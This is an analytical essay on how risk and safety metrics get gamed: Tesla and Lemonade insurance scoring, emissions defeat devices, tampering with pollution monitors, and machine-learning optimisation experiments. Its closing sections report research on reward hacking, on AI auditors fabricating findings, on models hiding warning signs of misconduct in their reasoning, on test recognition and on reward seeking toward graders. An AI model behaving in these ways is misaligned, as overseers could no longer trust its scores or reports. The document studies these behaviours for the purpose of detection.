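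Tesla doesn't give gaming as a reason for any of these changes. It describes versions 2.1, 2.2 and 3.0 as more accurate or improved assessments of collision risk, based on tens of billions of miles of driving. It doesn't explain why it dropped collision warnings or include their removal in its list of key changes. Exempting yellow lights removed a reason to run them, but it also removed a penalty that Tesla may have considered unfair. One owner's score had fallen to 97 for a day because he stopped at a yellow light, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Safety Score Algorithm Is Extremely Sensitive*.

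Changes in Tesla's formulas are weak evidence against widespread gaming. In the earliest version that Tesla still lists, each percentage point of hard braking raised predicted collisions by 13%. The increase was 18% in version 2.1, 24% in 2.2 and 26% in 3.0. If drivers had widely learned to brake gently without becoming safer, hard braking should have become a worse predictor of crashes, but its predicted effect grew. The evidence is weak because Tesla changed the other factors at the same time and fitted the formulas to its whole fleet, including drivers who gained nothing from a high score.

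### Full marks for the software

The most important change in version 3.0 concerns miles driven by the software. Version 2.2 left them out of the average. Version 3.0 gives each of them a score of 100:

Combined score = (share of software miles × 100) + (share of other miles × manual score)

A driver with a manual score of 80 who uses the software for 60% of miles gets 60 + 32 = 92, even though his own driving hasn't changed.

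Tesla says that this combined score determines the next month's premium in some states, although some states cap the changes. Version 3.0 began in April 2026 with new policies in six states, including Texas and Arizona, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Insurance Update* (2026). Tesla extended it to Florida and Maryland later that month, according to Tesla North's *Florida and Maryland Tesla Owners Can Now Lower Their Insurance* (2026). Elsewhere, customers may get a discount of up to 10% on certain coverages for using the software, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance*. California customers can see a score, but it doesn't affect their premium.

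Under version 2.2, a car's monthly premium could change by up to 50% in either direction, according to Coverager's *Tesla Insurance is heading to Florida*. By comparison, the average discount in Jin and Vasserman's study was about 7%. Driving laps of the block, a trick from 2021, should now be less worthwhile because Tesla also charges for distance.

The score of 100 doesn't measure how well the software drove. It would stay at 100 even if the next update made the software crash twice as often. Lambert (September 2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* that, by Tesla's own data, the software was engaged when a Model Y turning left killed a teacher. Version 3.0 also gives a 100 to the miles the software drives on such a trip. One crash is little evidence of the software's average crash rate, but a score that is always 100 can't be used to estimate that rate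 either.

The number depends on an assumption about the software. Because the score is calculated linearly from predicted collisions, 100 corresponds to 0.328 collisions per million miles, the rate predicted for a faultless manual driver. The table shows how much safer than each driver the software would have to be for the combined score to be accurate.

| Manual score | Predicted collisions per million manual miles | Combined score at 60% software miles | Reduction in collisions that a score of 100 assumes |
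|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 100 | 0% |
| 90 | 0.50 | 96 | 35% |
| 80 | 0.68 | 92 | 52% |
| 70 | 0.85 | 88 | 61% |

The worst manual drivers gain the most, which is fair if the software replaces their bad driving. But a person still has to supervise the software, and someone who tailgates and brakes late may also be slow to take over.

### What the score leaves out

The formula ignores manual driving in the five seconds after the driver or the car turns the software off. The earliest listed version ignored three seconds. Tesla gives no reason for either figure, but a sensible one is that a driver who grabs the wheel and brakes hard to avoid an accident shouldn't lose points for the software's mistake. But the moments when a human has to rescue the car are probably the most useful evidence about the software, and the exclusion keeps them out of both parts of the combined score.

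The score also measures little about how well drivers supervise the software. Its one direct measure is forced disengagement, which lowers an otherwise faultless driver's score by 3.4 points. That penalty applies only to the manual part of the score, so the penalty for not watching the software shrinks as drivers rely on it more. A forced disengagement every day would lower the combined score by about three points for someone who uses the software for 10% of miles, but by only a third of a point for someone who uses it for 90%.

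Late-night driving seems to have a similar gap. Version 2.2 counted it even when the software was engaged, but version 3.0 measures every factor over manual miles only, so a driver can avoid the penalty for driving home at 2 am by turning the software on. If the software is safer than the driver at that hour, this reduces the risk, as the insurer wanted. Otherwise it is gaming, because the risk hasn't fallen and the score improves only because miles driven with the software on always score 100.

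Tesla set this rule, although state regulators have to approve its insurance before the company can sell it. As an insurer, Tesla loses money if it underestimates how often cars crash while the software is driving, but as a software company, it benefits when cheaper insurance persuades customers to buy or subscribe to Full Self-Driving. An AI insurer could make a similar mistake by giving full marks to every reply from an approved model, especially if the model provider owned the insurer.

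### What evidence could justify a score of 100

Tesla's *Article 39*, written to win approval for the software in Europe, gives some support for the company's rule. It compares the software with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. Major collisions were 40–69% less frequent with the software, depending on the type of road, and minor ones 48–59%. Taken at face value, these figures would roughly justify giving the software a score of 100 when the driver's own score is between 80 and 90.

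Drivers choose when to use the software. If they turn it on in clear weather and take over in heavy traffic, it will look safer than it is. Tesla separated the data by type of road but did not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla describes the results as "observational associations", not as causal estimates.

A better test would be a randomised trial, in which Tesla could offer the software discount to randomly chosen policyholders and compare all their claims with everyone else's. These would include claims for crashes in manual driving and just after a takeover, which an insurer also has to pay for. Tesla would not need to decide whether the human or the software caused each crash. The staggered launch across states also allows a cheaper comparison, like Jin and Vasserman's, of how claims changed in states with and without the new rule.

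If manual driving causes 0.5 collisions per million miles and the software halves that, a standard power calculation suggests either study would need about 94 million miles in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly 8,000 cars per group, each driven 12,000 miles in a year, and more if the treated group uses the software for only some of its miles. Tesla could manage this, since its customers drove nearly two billion miles with the software in 2025.

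### Lemonade's half-price miles

Lemonade, an American insurer that has no stake in selling the software, began offering a simpler deal in Arizona in January 2026 and planned to add Oregon in February. Lemonade takes 50% off the price of each mile that Full Self-Driving drives. With the customer's permission, it gets the mileage through Tesla's Fleet API, a data connection. The car needs recent hardware and software.

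The saving on the whole bill is smaller than 50%, because customers pay what NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* describes as a base rate plus a few cents per mile. Suppose the base rate is $50 a month and each mile costs six cents. A customer whose car travels 1,000 miles in a month would normally pay $110. If the software drives 600 of those miles, the bill falls to $92, a saving of 16%.

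Lemonade's president, Shai Wininger, said that 50% was the company's estimate of how much a driver improves by using the software, not of how well the software would drive alone, according to Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount*. This is the right quantity for an insurer to estimate, since it pays for the crashes that the driver and the software have together.

The evidence Lemonade offers customers comes from Tesla, which reports 52% fewer crashes overall, 63% fewer off the highway and only 14% fewer on it. If those figures are right, a flat discount suits an average mix of roads but is far too generous to someone who uses the software only on highways. If the undiscounted rate is six cents a mile, that customer pays three cents for miles that should cost just over five, unless Lemonade corrects for this elsewhere in its prices. Tesla also reports that most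 miles driven with the software in 2025 were on highways. The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with the European document, which reports at least 40% fewer major collisions on every type of road. The two comparisons may cover different periods or kinds of crash, but an insurer would need to know which applies to its customers.

Lemonade has an advantage over Tesla's fixed score of 100. Its models predict risk according to the car's software version, as Claims Journal (2026) reported, so it could charge more after a bad update without redesigning a score. So far it has promised only that prices will fall as the software gets safer. Its own claims will also give it an outside measurement of whether half price was too low, but it still depends on Tesla's data to know which miles the software drove.

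## Emissions tests and continuous pollution monitors

Air pollution regulators have no insurance claims to check their data against. For decades, they tested each new car model in a laboratory, and more recently they have relied on continuous sensors. Researchers have compared both kinds of data with measurements that the polluter didn't control, such as road tests and satellite readings.

### How a car can recognise a test

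In a laboratory emissions test, the car stays in place while its wheels turn on rollers. A driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust. The main American sequence for city driving lasts 1,877 seconds, covers 11.04 miles and averages 21.2 mph. Regulators publish the speeds and other conditions so that independent laboratories can repeat the test.

Because the test procedure is published, manufacturers also know what a car's sensors will read during a test. They can then build a defeat device, a mechanism that makes the car behave differently in a test than on the road. Contag, Li and colleagues (2017) describe its two parts in *How They Did It*. One checks whether current conditions rule out a test, and if they do, the other changes how the engine runs.

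The detection can be crude, because mistaking an ordinary trip for a test does the manufacturer little harm, since the car just runs cleanly for a while. The software can therefore assume a test until something rules it out. For example, after ten minutes at a steady 60 mph, a car has gone ten miles. At the test's average speed it would have gone about three and a half, so the software can rule out that test.

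Laboratories ran the emissions test with the air conditioning off, and General Motors relied on that one difference from ordinary driving. From 1991 to 1995, its Cadillac engines used a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but raised carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

### The 1998 settlements with truck engine makers

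In October 1998, seven makers of heavy-duty diesel engines, including Caterpillar, Cummins and Volvo, agreed to spend more than $1 billion to settle charges of illegal pollution. The total included a civil penalty of $83.4 million, then the largest in environmental enforcement, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ, EPA Announce One Billion Dollar Settlement with Diesel Engine Industry* (1998).

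The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says truck engine makers had sold 1.3 million engines that could pass its test and then turn off their emission controls on the highway, where they emitted up to three times the usual level of nitrogen oxides (NOx). In Transport Topics' *Volkswagen Scandal Harkens Back to Truck Engine Makers' 1998 Battle With EPA* (2015), an EPA official explains that the engine's computer sensed timing, speed and temperature. NOx stayed low only in conditions similar to the test.

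The companies denied breaking the law, and Transport Topics' *Diesel Engine Makers Say EPA Knew About Designs and Test* reports that they felt betrayed by the agency. According to the Federal Register's summary, the government's complaint against Cummins alleged that the company had not adequately disclosed its software strategies. The dispute was partly about what the regulator could have known. An AI insurer could have the same dispute with a deployer that mentioned a change of settings somewhere in its technical documents.

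### How road measurements exposed Volkswagen

A laboratory that repeats the standard test will keep getting the clean result. In 2014, Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University instead used portable instruments to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation. Two Volkswagens that had met the NOx limit in the laboratory emitted 5 to 35 times the limit on the road. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it.

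In September 2015, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests, and the company soon admitted that 11 million of its diesel cars worldwide had the cheating software, according to Scientific American. In some cases the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

Contag and colleagues later worked out how the software recognised a test. They examined code for a Bosch engine controller, which they obtained from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops and from car-tuning enthusiasts. The detection logic had the innocuous name "acoustic condition". It checked the coolant, fuel and oil temperatures and the air pressure when the engine started, then compared the distance the car had covered with the time since it began to move. If the distance fell outside the limits around every known test cycle, the engine switched to its road settings.

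Volkswagen's test detection became more elaborate. The distance check first appears in code from May 2007. From 2009 the software compared each trip with ten profiles instead of seven, and for three of them it also checked the steering. A car on rollers doesn't need to steer, so the software ruled out those three profiles if the wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for over a second.

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program to search for this kind of check in other versions of the code. It found 406 potential defeat devices in 926 software versions spanning eight years, but it automatically confirmed the effect on the engine for only one subsystem. Even so, the scheme is hard to explain as the work of one engineer on one model.

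Volkswagen had a financial reason to cheat. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine lowers NOx but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, against a required 120,000. The relative cost of gaming, k in the earlier discount model, was tiny because a better filter adds to the cost of every car, while a few lines of code can be copied into millions of cars almost for free.

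The same researchers found a simpler mechanism in the Fiat 500X. The car cleaned its NOx trap less often after the engine had run for 1,600 seconds, about the length of a standard test. Fiat Chrysler had said that its diesel cars had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test. A timer has much the same effect if every test is short, even though it doesn't strictly detect anything. Some AI models also recognise tests, and an evaluator who always uses the same short set of questions makes this easier.

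### Tuning to the test within the law

A car may legally reduce its emission controls in some conditions, for example when the engine is starting or needs protection from damage. American and European law define these exemptions in almost the same way but, according to ICCT (2016), differ on disclosure and penalties. A manufacturer seeking American approval must list every device that changes the emission controls, justify each one and state what it senses.

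These exemptions allowed a large gap between laboratory and road emissions in Europe. After the Volkswagen scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. The University of Michigan reports that about 90% exceeded the NOx limit they had met in the laboratory, and emissions averaged more than six times the limit. Most of the manufacturers hadn't hidden their devices, which they claimed were exempt.

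Car manufacturers could lower their official fuel consumption figures without a defeat device. They could choose a light version of the car, fit tyres that roll easily and charge the battery fully before the test. The ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* series compared official figures with drivers' fuel records. Real consumption was less than 10% above the official figure in 2001 and about 40% above it in 2017.

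The gap widened as more money came to depend on the rating. Several European countries taxed cars by their official carbon dioxide emissions, and from 2009 the EU set binding targets for each manufacturer's average. Car makers also made real improvements in this period, so the gap measures only the part of the reported progress that did not occur on the road.

Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, conclude that car buyers usually benefit when manufacturers game emissions tests. A misleading rating leads some people to choose the wrong car, but tuning a car for the test costs less than making it more efficient, and manufacturers pass on some of the saving in lower prices. In most of their simulations, the lower prices were worth more to buyers than accurate ratings, even when buyers believed the misleading ones. The extra carbon dioxide harms everyone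 else. If AI is similar, an insurer can't count on a deployer's customers to complain about a flattering safety score, since they may be getting a cheaper service because of it.

### Road tests and on-board meters

From September 2017, the EU required new car models to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments, as well as the laboratory test. Volkswagen's distance check would be of little use in the road test, because traffic makes every drive different. But the rules limit the temperature, altitude and driving style in a valid test, so a manufacturer can tune its cars to those limits. At first, the EU also allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road.

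New cars in the EU have also had to carry fuel meters since 2021. The European Commission published the first results in 2024. Petrol and diesel cars used about a fifth more fuel than officially rated, but plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as their official rating.

Most of the hybrid gap arose because the official formula assumed that drivers would charge their cars often and drive mostly on electricity, which they didn't. Tesla's score of 100 for every mile its software drives has the same weakness. The meters allowed the EU to check its assumption about hybrids, and the EU has reduced the assumed electric share for models approved from 2025.

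The EU's Euro 7 regulation, adopted in 2024, extends on-board measurement from fuel to pollutants. Cars must monitor their exhaust and detect when emissions are too high. Manufacturers must also protect the emission controls, the fuel meter and the odometer against tampering. The rules were due to apply from 29 November 2026 to newly approved models of cars and vans, and a year later to all new ones. On that timetable, they had applied for less than a week as of early December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work.

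Experience with older systems suggests that tampering will be a problem. In 2020, the EPA's enforcement staff estimated that people had removed or disabled the emission controls on more than 550,000 American diesel pickup trucks in about a decade, about 15% of those that originally had them. The trucks had diagnostic systems that should have detected this, but the software that owners bought to bypass the controls could also stop the diagnostics from reporting a fault. Owners and garages did this tampering, whereas manufacturers cheated on laboratory tests, because manufacturers control a vehicle only until it is sold and owners then have it for years.

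### What happened when China automated its air monitors

Air-quality stations resemble AI telemetry more than car tests do, because many measure all day and upload the readings automatically. Chinese cities provide a test of automation's effects, because their leaders have had a motive to report clean air since at least 2005, when the central government began to judge them partly on environmental goals.

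Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared reported pollution just before and just after monitoring became automatic. Cities switched on different days, and there is no reason for actual pollution to rise on exactly the day of the switch, so a sudden jump suggests that the earlier reports were too low. Across 654 comparisons, reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automated readings were right, the earlier ones were about a quarter too low.

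Greenstone and colleagues also found that the under-reporting was larger in poorer cities. New instruments can give different readings even when everyone is honest, but that wouldn't easily explain this pattern. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, which suggests that residents had believed the old figures and taken too few precautions.

Monitors at American embassies and consulates are another check on local data. In *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs* (2021), Turiel and Kaufmann found statistically significant differences between their readings and those of local government stations in five large cities. This is weaker evidence of gaming, since accurate monitors in different parts of a city can give different readings.

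### Power plants and satellites

Automatic sensors didn't guarantee honest data from factories. In *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) studied coal plants whose chimney sensors reported sulphur dioxide every hour. On 1 July 2014, the plants' legal limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most areas, and to 50 in populous and heavily polluted ones.

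The outside measurement came from a NASA satellite, which plant managers couldn't influence. The satellite detects sulphur dioxide from every source in an area, so the researchers focused on 35 plants that each had at least half of the coal generating capacity within 35 kilometres.

| | Areas with the 200 mg limit | Areas with the 50 mg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change that plants reported | Down 32.5% | Down 51% |
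| Change that the satellite measured | Down 20.8% | No significant change (up 0.4%) |

The paper gives percentages in log points, which exaggerate large falls, so its 51% is about 40% in ordinary terms. The satellite figure should be smaller than the chimney figure even if the plants are honest, because it includes pollution from elsewhere. In the areas with the looser limit, the satellite figure was 64% as large as the chimney figure. At that ratio, the satellite should have shown a fall of about 33% in the strict areas, which is outside its margin of error of a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 20%.

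The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the strict areas supplied only 190 monthly observations, which implies about seven isolated plants. Karplus and colleagues checked whether extra pollution from nearby factories had cancelled out a real improvement, but found no sign of it.

They suggest several ways the plants could have done it. Managers may have falsified readings or left out bad ones. In the strict areas, plants reported much better compliance after gaps in the data. These gaps lasted 19 days on average, and the plants blamed them on faulty emission controls. A plant could also have shifted production to dirtier boilers without sensors, which would displace pollution rather than falsify data. The penalty for falsifying data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit, so a manager who could not meet the limit had a reason to falsify the data.

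Not all plants falsified their data. After the deadline, the share of hourly readings within the limit in the strict areas fell from 100% to about 50%. Plants that were free to invent their data would presumably have reported better compliance. The pattern fits the earlier economic models fairly well. Most plants that could meet the new limit at a reasonable cost seem to have done so, and gaming became more attractive where real compliance was expensive.

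### Cleaner air on the days that count

Many American monitors of fine particles measured only one day in six. A technician had to visit to change the filter, and according to 1993 figures, a site cost $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it ran daily. The EPA published the monitoring dates in advance. A county that exceeded the national limits faced stricter rules for its factories and could lose federal money for roads.

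*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to measure the air, on every day of the cycle, around 1,193 sites that are monitored one day in six. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped abruptly on the sixth. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent cause.

Zou found no such gap where nobody had a reason to create one, either around sites that measured every day or around more than 800 sites that followed the six-day calendar for pollutants without a legal limit. When a monitor closed for good, the gap around it disappeared because the air got dirtier on the formerly monitored days and hardly changed on the others. Polluters had apparently been cutting emissions on monitored days without raising them on other days to compensate.

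The readings were correct, and the air really was cleaner when the monitor was on. The mistake was treating those days as typical. This is a form of test detection in which the calendar shows when the test will happen.

The average gap is small, but it was over 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when the air had recently been clean. At 7%, a county that averaged 14.5 micrograms per cubic metre on monitored days would have a true average of about 15.3, above the limit of 15 that applied at the time. (This assumes that the satellite's percentage also holds at ground level.)

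Local governments seem to have helped through public warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy when officials expect bad air. Zou found that these warnings were 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, though that accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings he studied. Counties with many wood-product manufacturers also tended to have large gaps, probably because these plants often run below capacity and can easily move work to another day.

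Measuring more often may help. Around sites that ran every third day, Zou's estimate of the gap was less than 0.3% and not statistically significant. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that, in data from 2014 to 2020, fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher on off-days at such sites and about 4% higher when daily sites were offline. Its result for sites that ran every sixth day was inconclusive.

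Zou's method is more convincing because he used satellite data with as little processing as possible. The inspectors used estimates from a model that combined satellite data with weather and readings from ground monitors, which makes the estimates a poor guide to pollution when those monitors are off. Daily sites also go offline for reasons that may be connected with pollution, such as equipment failing in wildfire smoke. The inspectors said their results didn't indicate malicious behaviour at any specific site.

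They still recommended that the EPA stop sharing the schedule with the public, and the agency agreed. Lazear's work on speed traps suggests that secrecy can help if penalties are high. But anyone with a few weeks of past readings can work out a fixed three-day cycle, so the EPA would have to vary the dates to keep them secret, which would take more of technicians' time.

### Monitors that went offline before bad air

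A monitor that runs every day has no schedule to exploit, but someone can still switch it off. In September 2013, officials closed two of three lanes to the George Washington Bridge at Fort Lee, New Jersey, as political revenge, causing days of traffic jams. A nearby air monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade, which the EPA blamed on an equipment fault.

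Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for a wider pattern by using Jersey City's pollution warnings to identify when officials expected bad air. The city's monitor normally delivered 88% of its readings. On the days of 21 warnings between 2007 and 2014, that figure dropped by 28 percentage points, or about a third.

They then tested 1,359 continuous monitors in 167 counties. Most monitors had few warnings to study, so the researchers compared each result with results from random dates. With so many monitors, about 68 would look suspicious by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After correcting for these false alarms and inspecting the patterns by eye, they identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be flagged as suspicious if its county was already breaking the national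 limits.

EPA officials suggested to Mu and colleagues that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for the pollution. The researchers replied that this didn't fit the data, because the monitors then missed the peaks that the maintenance was supposed to prepare them for. The inspectors describe an internal EPA analysis from 2022 that found more missing data on high-pollution days than on other days at 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites, but no such tendency in the network as a whole.

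The rules did little to discourage these gaps. A monitor could typically miss up to 25% of its readings in a quarter, and the EPA ignored the missing days when it calculated averages. Suppose pollution is 10 on 75 days of a 90-day quarter and 40 on the other 15. The true average is 15. If the monitor is offline on the 15 bad days, the reported average is 10, and the data are still 83% complete. An insurer that required an AI deployer to send telemetry at least 75% of the time would likewise let the deployer leave out its worst periods.

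Filling gaps in the data with estimates from nearby monitors would reduce the reward for switching a monitor off. Mu and colleagues could do this for 38.6% of missing fine-particle readings. The rest came from places too far from a working monitor. At the suspicious monitors, the estimates were above 15 micrograms on 23% of missing days. An AI insurer would find it harder to fill gaps this way, because the behavior of one deployer's agent is weak evidence of what another deployer's agent did at the same time.

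Checking gaps by hand isn't a realistic alternative. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 data points in detail. The inspectors estimated that the agency enters 446,004 data points for fine particles alone over the three years an audit covers, including 2,964 codes that explain why a reading is missing.

### What continuous measurement closed and what it opened

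Continuous measurement removed the advantage of knowing the schedule. Zou found no six-day gap in pollution where monitors ran every day, and a carmaker can't benefit from cutting emissions only during a 31-minute test if an accurate sensor measures the exhaust all the time. Automation also made it harder for officials to record a lower number than the instrument showed. After both changes, a polluter who wanted to distort the data had to target the sensor or the people who run it.

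Sensors measure only the air that reaches them. China's environment ministry reported that a common trick was to spray water near automated stations, which lowered the readings. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. They sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low and put it back when pollution rose. The digital records in these cases are genuine, so a check for altered data would find nothing wrong. The retailer's log in the earlier example would also be genuine after the hard conversations moved to another channel.

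In 2016, China's central government took the stations away from cities and chose and paid six private firms to run them. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities responded by giving their assigned firm other work. The chance that a city awarded a contract to the firm running its monitors rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion.

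After such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite readings didn't change, according to slides for *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026). The firms are major suppliers of monitoring equipment, so some may have won the contracts on merit, but that wouldn't explain why pollution fell only in readings from the stations they ran. In the Gujarat auditor experiment, factories had paid their auditors directly. The Chinese reform ruled that out, but cities used the contracts to pay the firms instead.

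This gaming probably also made the air worse. Around the time of the contracts, air pollution enforcement dropped at firms within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with firms farther away. Once a city could get a good reading without cleaner air, it had less reason to act against polluters. An insurer that hires a model provider or security company to report on deployers should therefore ask what else the deployer buys from that company.

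Live data can also help a polluter game the monitor. In 2017, Texas supplied an industrial company with readings from a nearby air monitor every five minutes. According to a news report that the EPA's inspectors cite, the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. Oklahoma had given one of the same company's plants a similar feed, and withdrew it after receiving an allegation that a company was changing its operations to keep its readings within the limits. An AI insurer usually couldn't withdraw live data from a deployer, because the deployer needs the same data to run its system safely.

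## Experiments on machine-learning models

A deployer that watches live data can also game it without meaning to. Suppose the retailer's engineers edit the AI agent's instructions every week and keep an edit if the dashboard then shows fewer blocked replies. After a few months, they have kept four edits. Two made the agent more careful, and each cut its harmful drafts by 10%. The other two changed the agent's style, which happened to make harmful drafts harder to recognise, so the share the guardrail caught fell from 80% to 60%.

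The agent now writes 810 harmful drafts instead of 1,000, and the guardrail blocks 486 of them, down from 800. The dashboard shows a 39% improvement because it counts blocked drafts, but the number of harmful replies that reach customers has risen from 200 to 324. Nobody loosened the threshold or tried to mislead the insurer. The engineers kept both kinds of edit because both reduced the number of blocked drafts.

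The same thing can happen when a deployer adjusts thresholds or retrains the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Researchers call this kind of search "optimisation", and they have studied it in experiments where they can measure both the true goal and the signal. The experiments show what optimisation does to a signal, but there seems to be no published study of how often deployers optimise one.

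### When the score rises and quality falls

Chatbot developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. It is expensive to ask enough people whether the answers it scores higher really are better, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth and called them the gold reward. This model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these judgements to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and tracked how the gold reward changed.

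The researchers optimised for the proxy score in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and they keep the one with the highest score, much as the retailer's engineers keep the edit with the best reading. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from the original ones as a distance d. This is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gold score R, which starts at zero, followed these curves:

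Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how much each step of optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly that benefit disappears. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising after the gold score starts to fall.

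The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first ten answers, and the later decline is slow. This is mildly reassuring about a deployer that compares only a handful of prompts. But that reassurance depends on the candidates being fairly similar, as answers from one model to one question usually are. If one of the engineers' edits happens to stop the guardrail from detecting problems, they may find that edit in the first week.

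Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still worked for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one's.

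Random noise in the proxy can't explain why the gold score falls, because selecting partly for luck shrinks the real gain but doesn't turn it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. For an insurer, this fault is worse than random noise, because the insurer can end up paying a deployer to become less safe.

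### What later experiments have added

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with a much larger gold model, of 70 billion parameters, and asked how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the proxy's training data. They found that the gain in gold score is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K)

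where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the square of Gao and colleagues' distance. The formula fitted their results closely, with an R² of 97% to 99%. It confirms the early part of the 2022 curves, in which the gold score rises with distance, and gives a rough stopping point. Once K passes about ln M, more optimisation brings no further gain and may do harm.

Increasing the data a hundredfold, from M = 3,000 to M = 300,000, raises the best possible gain by only a quarter, because ln M rises from about 8.0 to 12.6. An AI insurer that bases its score on a few dozen claims has far less data. The formula doesn't apply directly to claims, because they are not comparisons between answers, but a score based on so little data probably can't withstand much optimisation.

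Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models capable of actively manipulating the proxy. They thought the models of 2022 were not capable of this, but more recent experiments have found models doing things that look a lot like it.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained AI auditors to investigate other models for bad behaviour. They first tried two simple rewards, one for how concerning the findings were and one based on a hidden behaviour they had planted in the target. The auditors gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or announcing conclusions they hadn't established. Rewards worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same target. The researchers also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare. With both changes, a small model matched a much larger one at auditing.

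This gaming makes the system under test look worse than it is, which is the opposite of what the retailer's gaming did. An insurer that judged its AI auditors by how many problems they found could raise premiums for problems that don't exist.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a warning sign in a model's written reasoning during training can make the sign rarer while the misconduct continues, according to *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026).

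### Models that side with their grader

A model can also behave well for the wrong reason. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) distinguishes reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend, from reward seeking, in which it works out what would score well and does that. The simulated boat that circled for bonus points was reward hacking but not reward seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that could cheat on a software test, but doesn't because it expects a grader to notice, is reward seeking without reward hacking, and its data would look fine to an insurer.

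Reward seeking is hard to measure because a grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers, usually rewards what the developers want. A model that tries to satisfy the grader then acts just like one that tries to satisfy the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two motives by giving models false beliefs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded one behavior and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped the two. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is seeking reward.

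The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, first tried this on models they had trained to please a particular party. The method usually identified that party correctly. The exception was a model trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers think they trained that model less successfully than the others.

They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a training run that taught it skills but included no safety training. On trivial coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, later snapshots sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. When the documents set two of those three against each other, the results changed much less during training. The shift toward the grader was clear in two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed in the other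 two.

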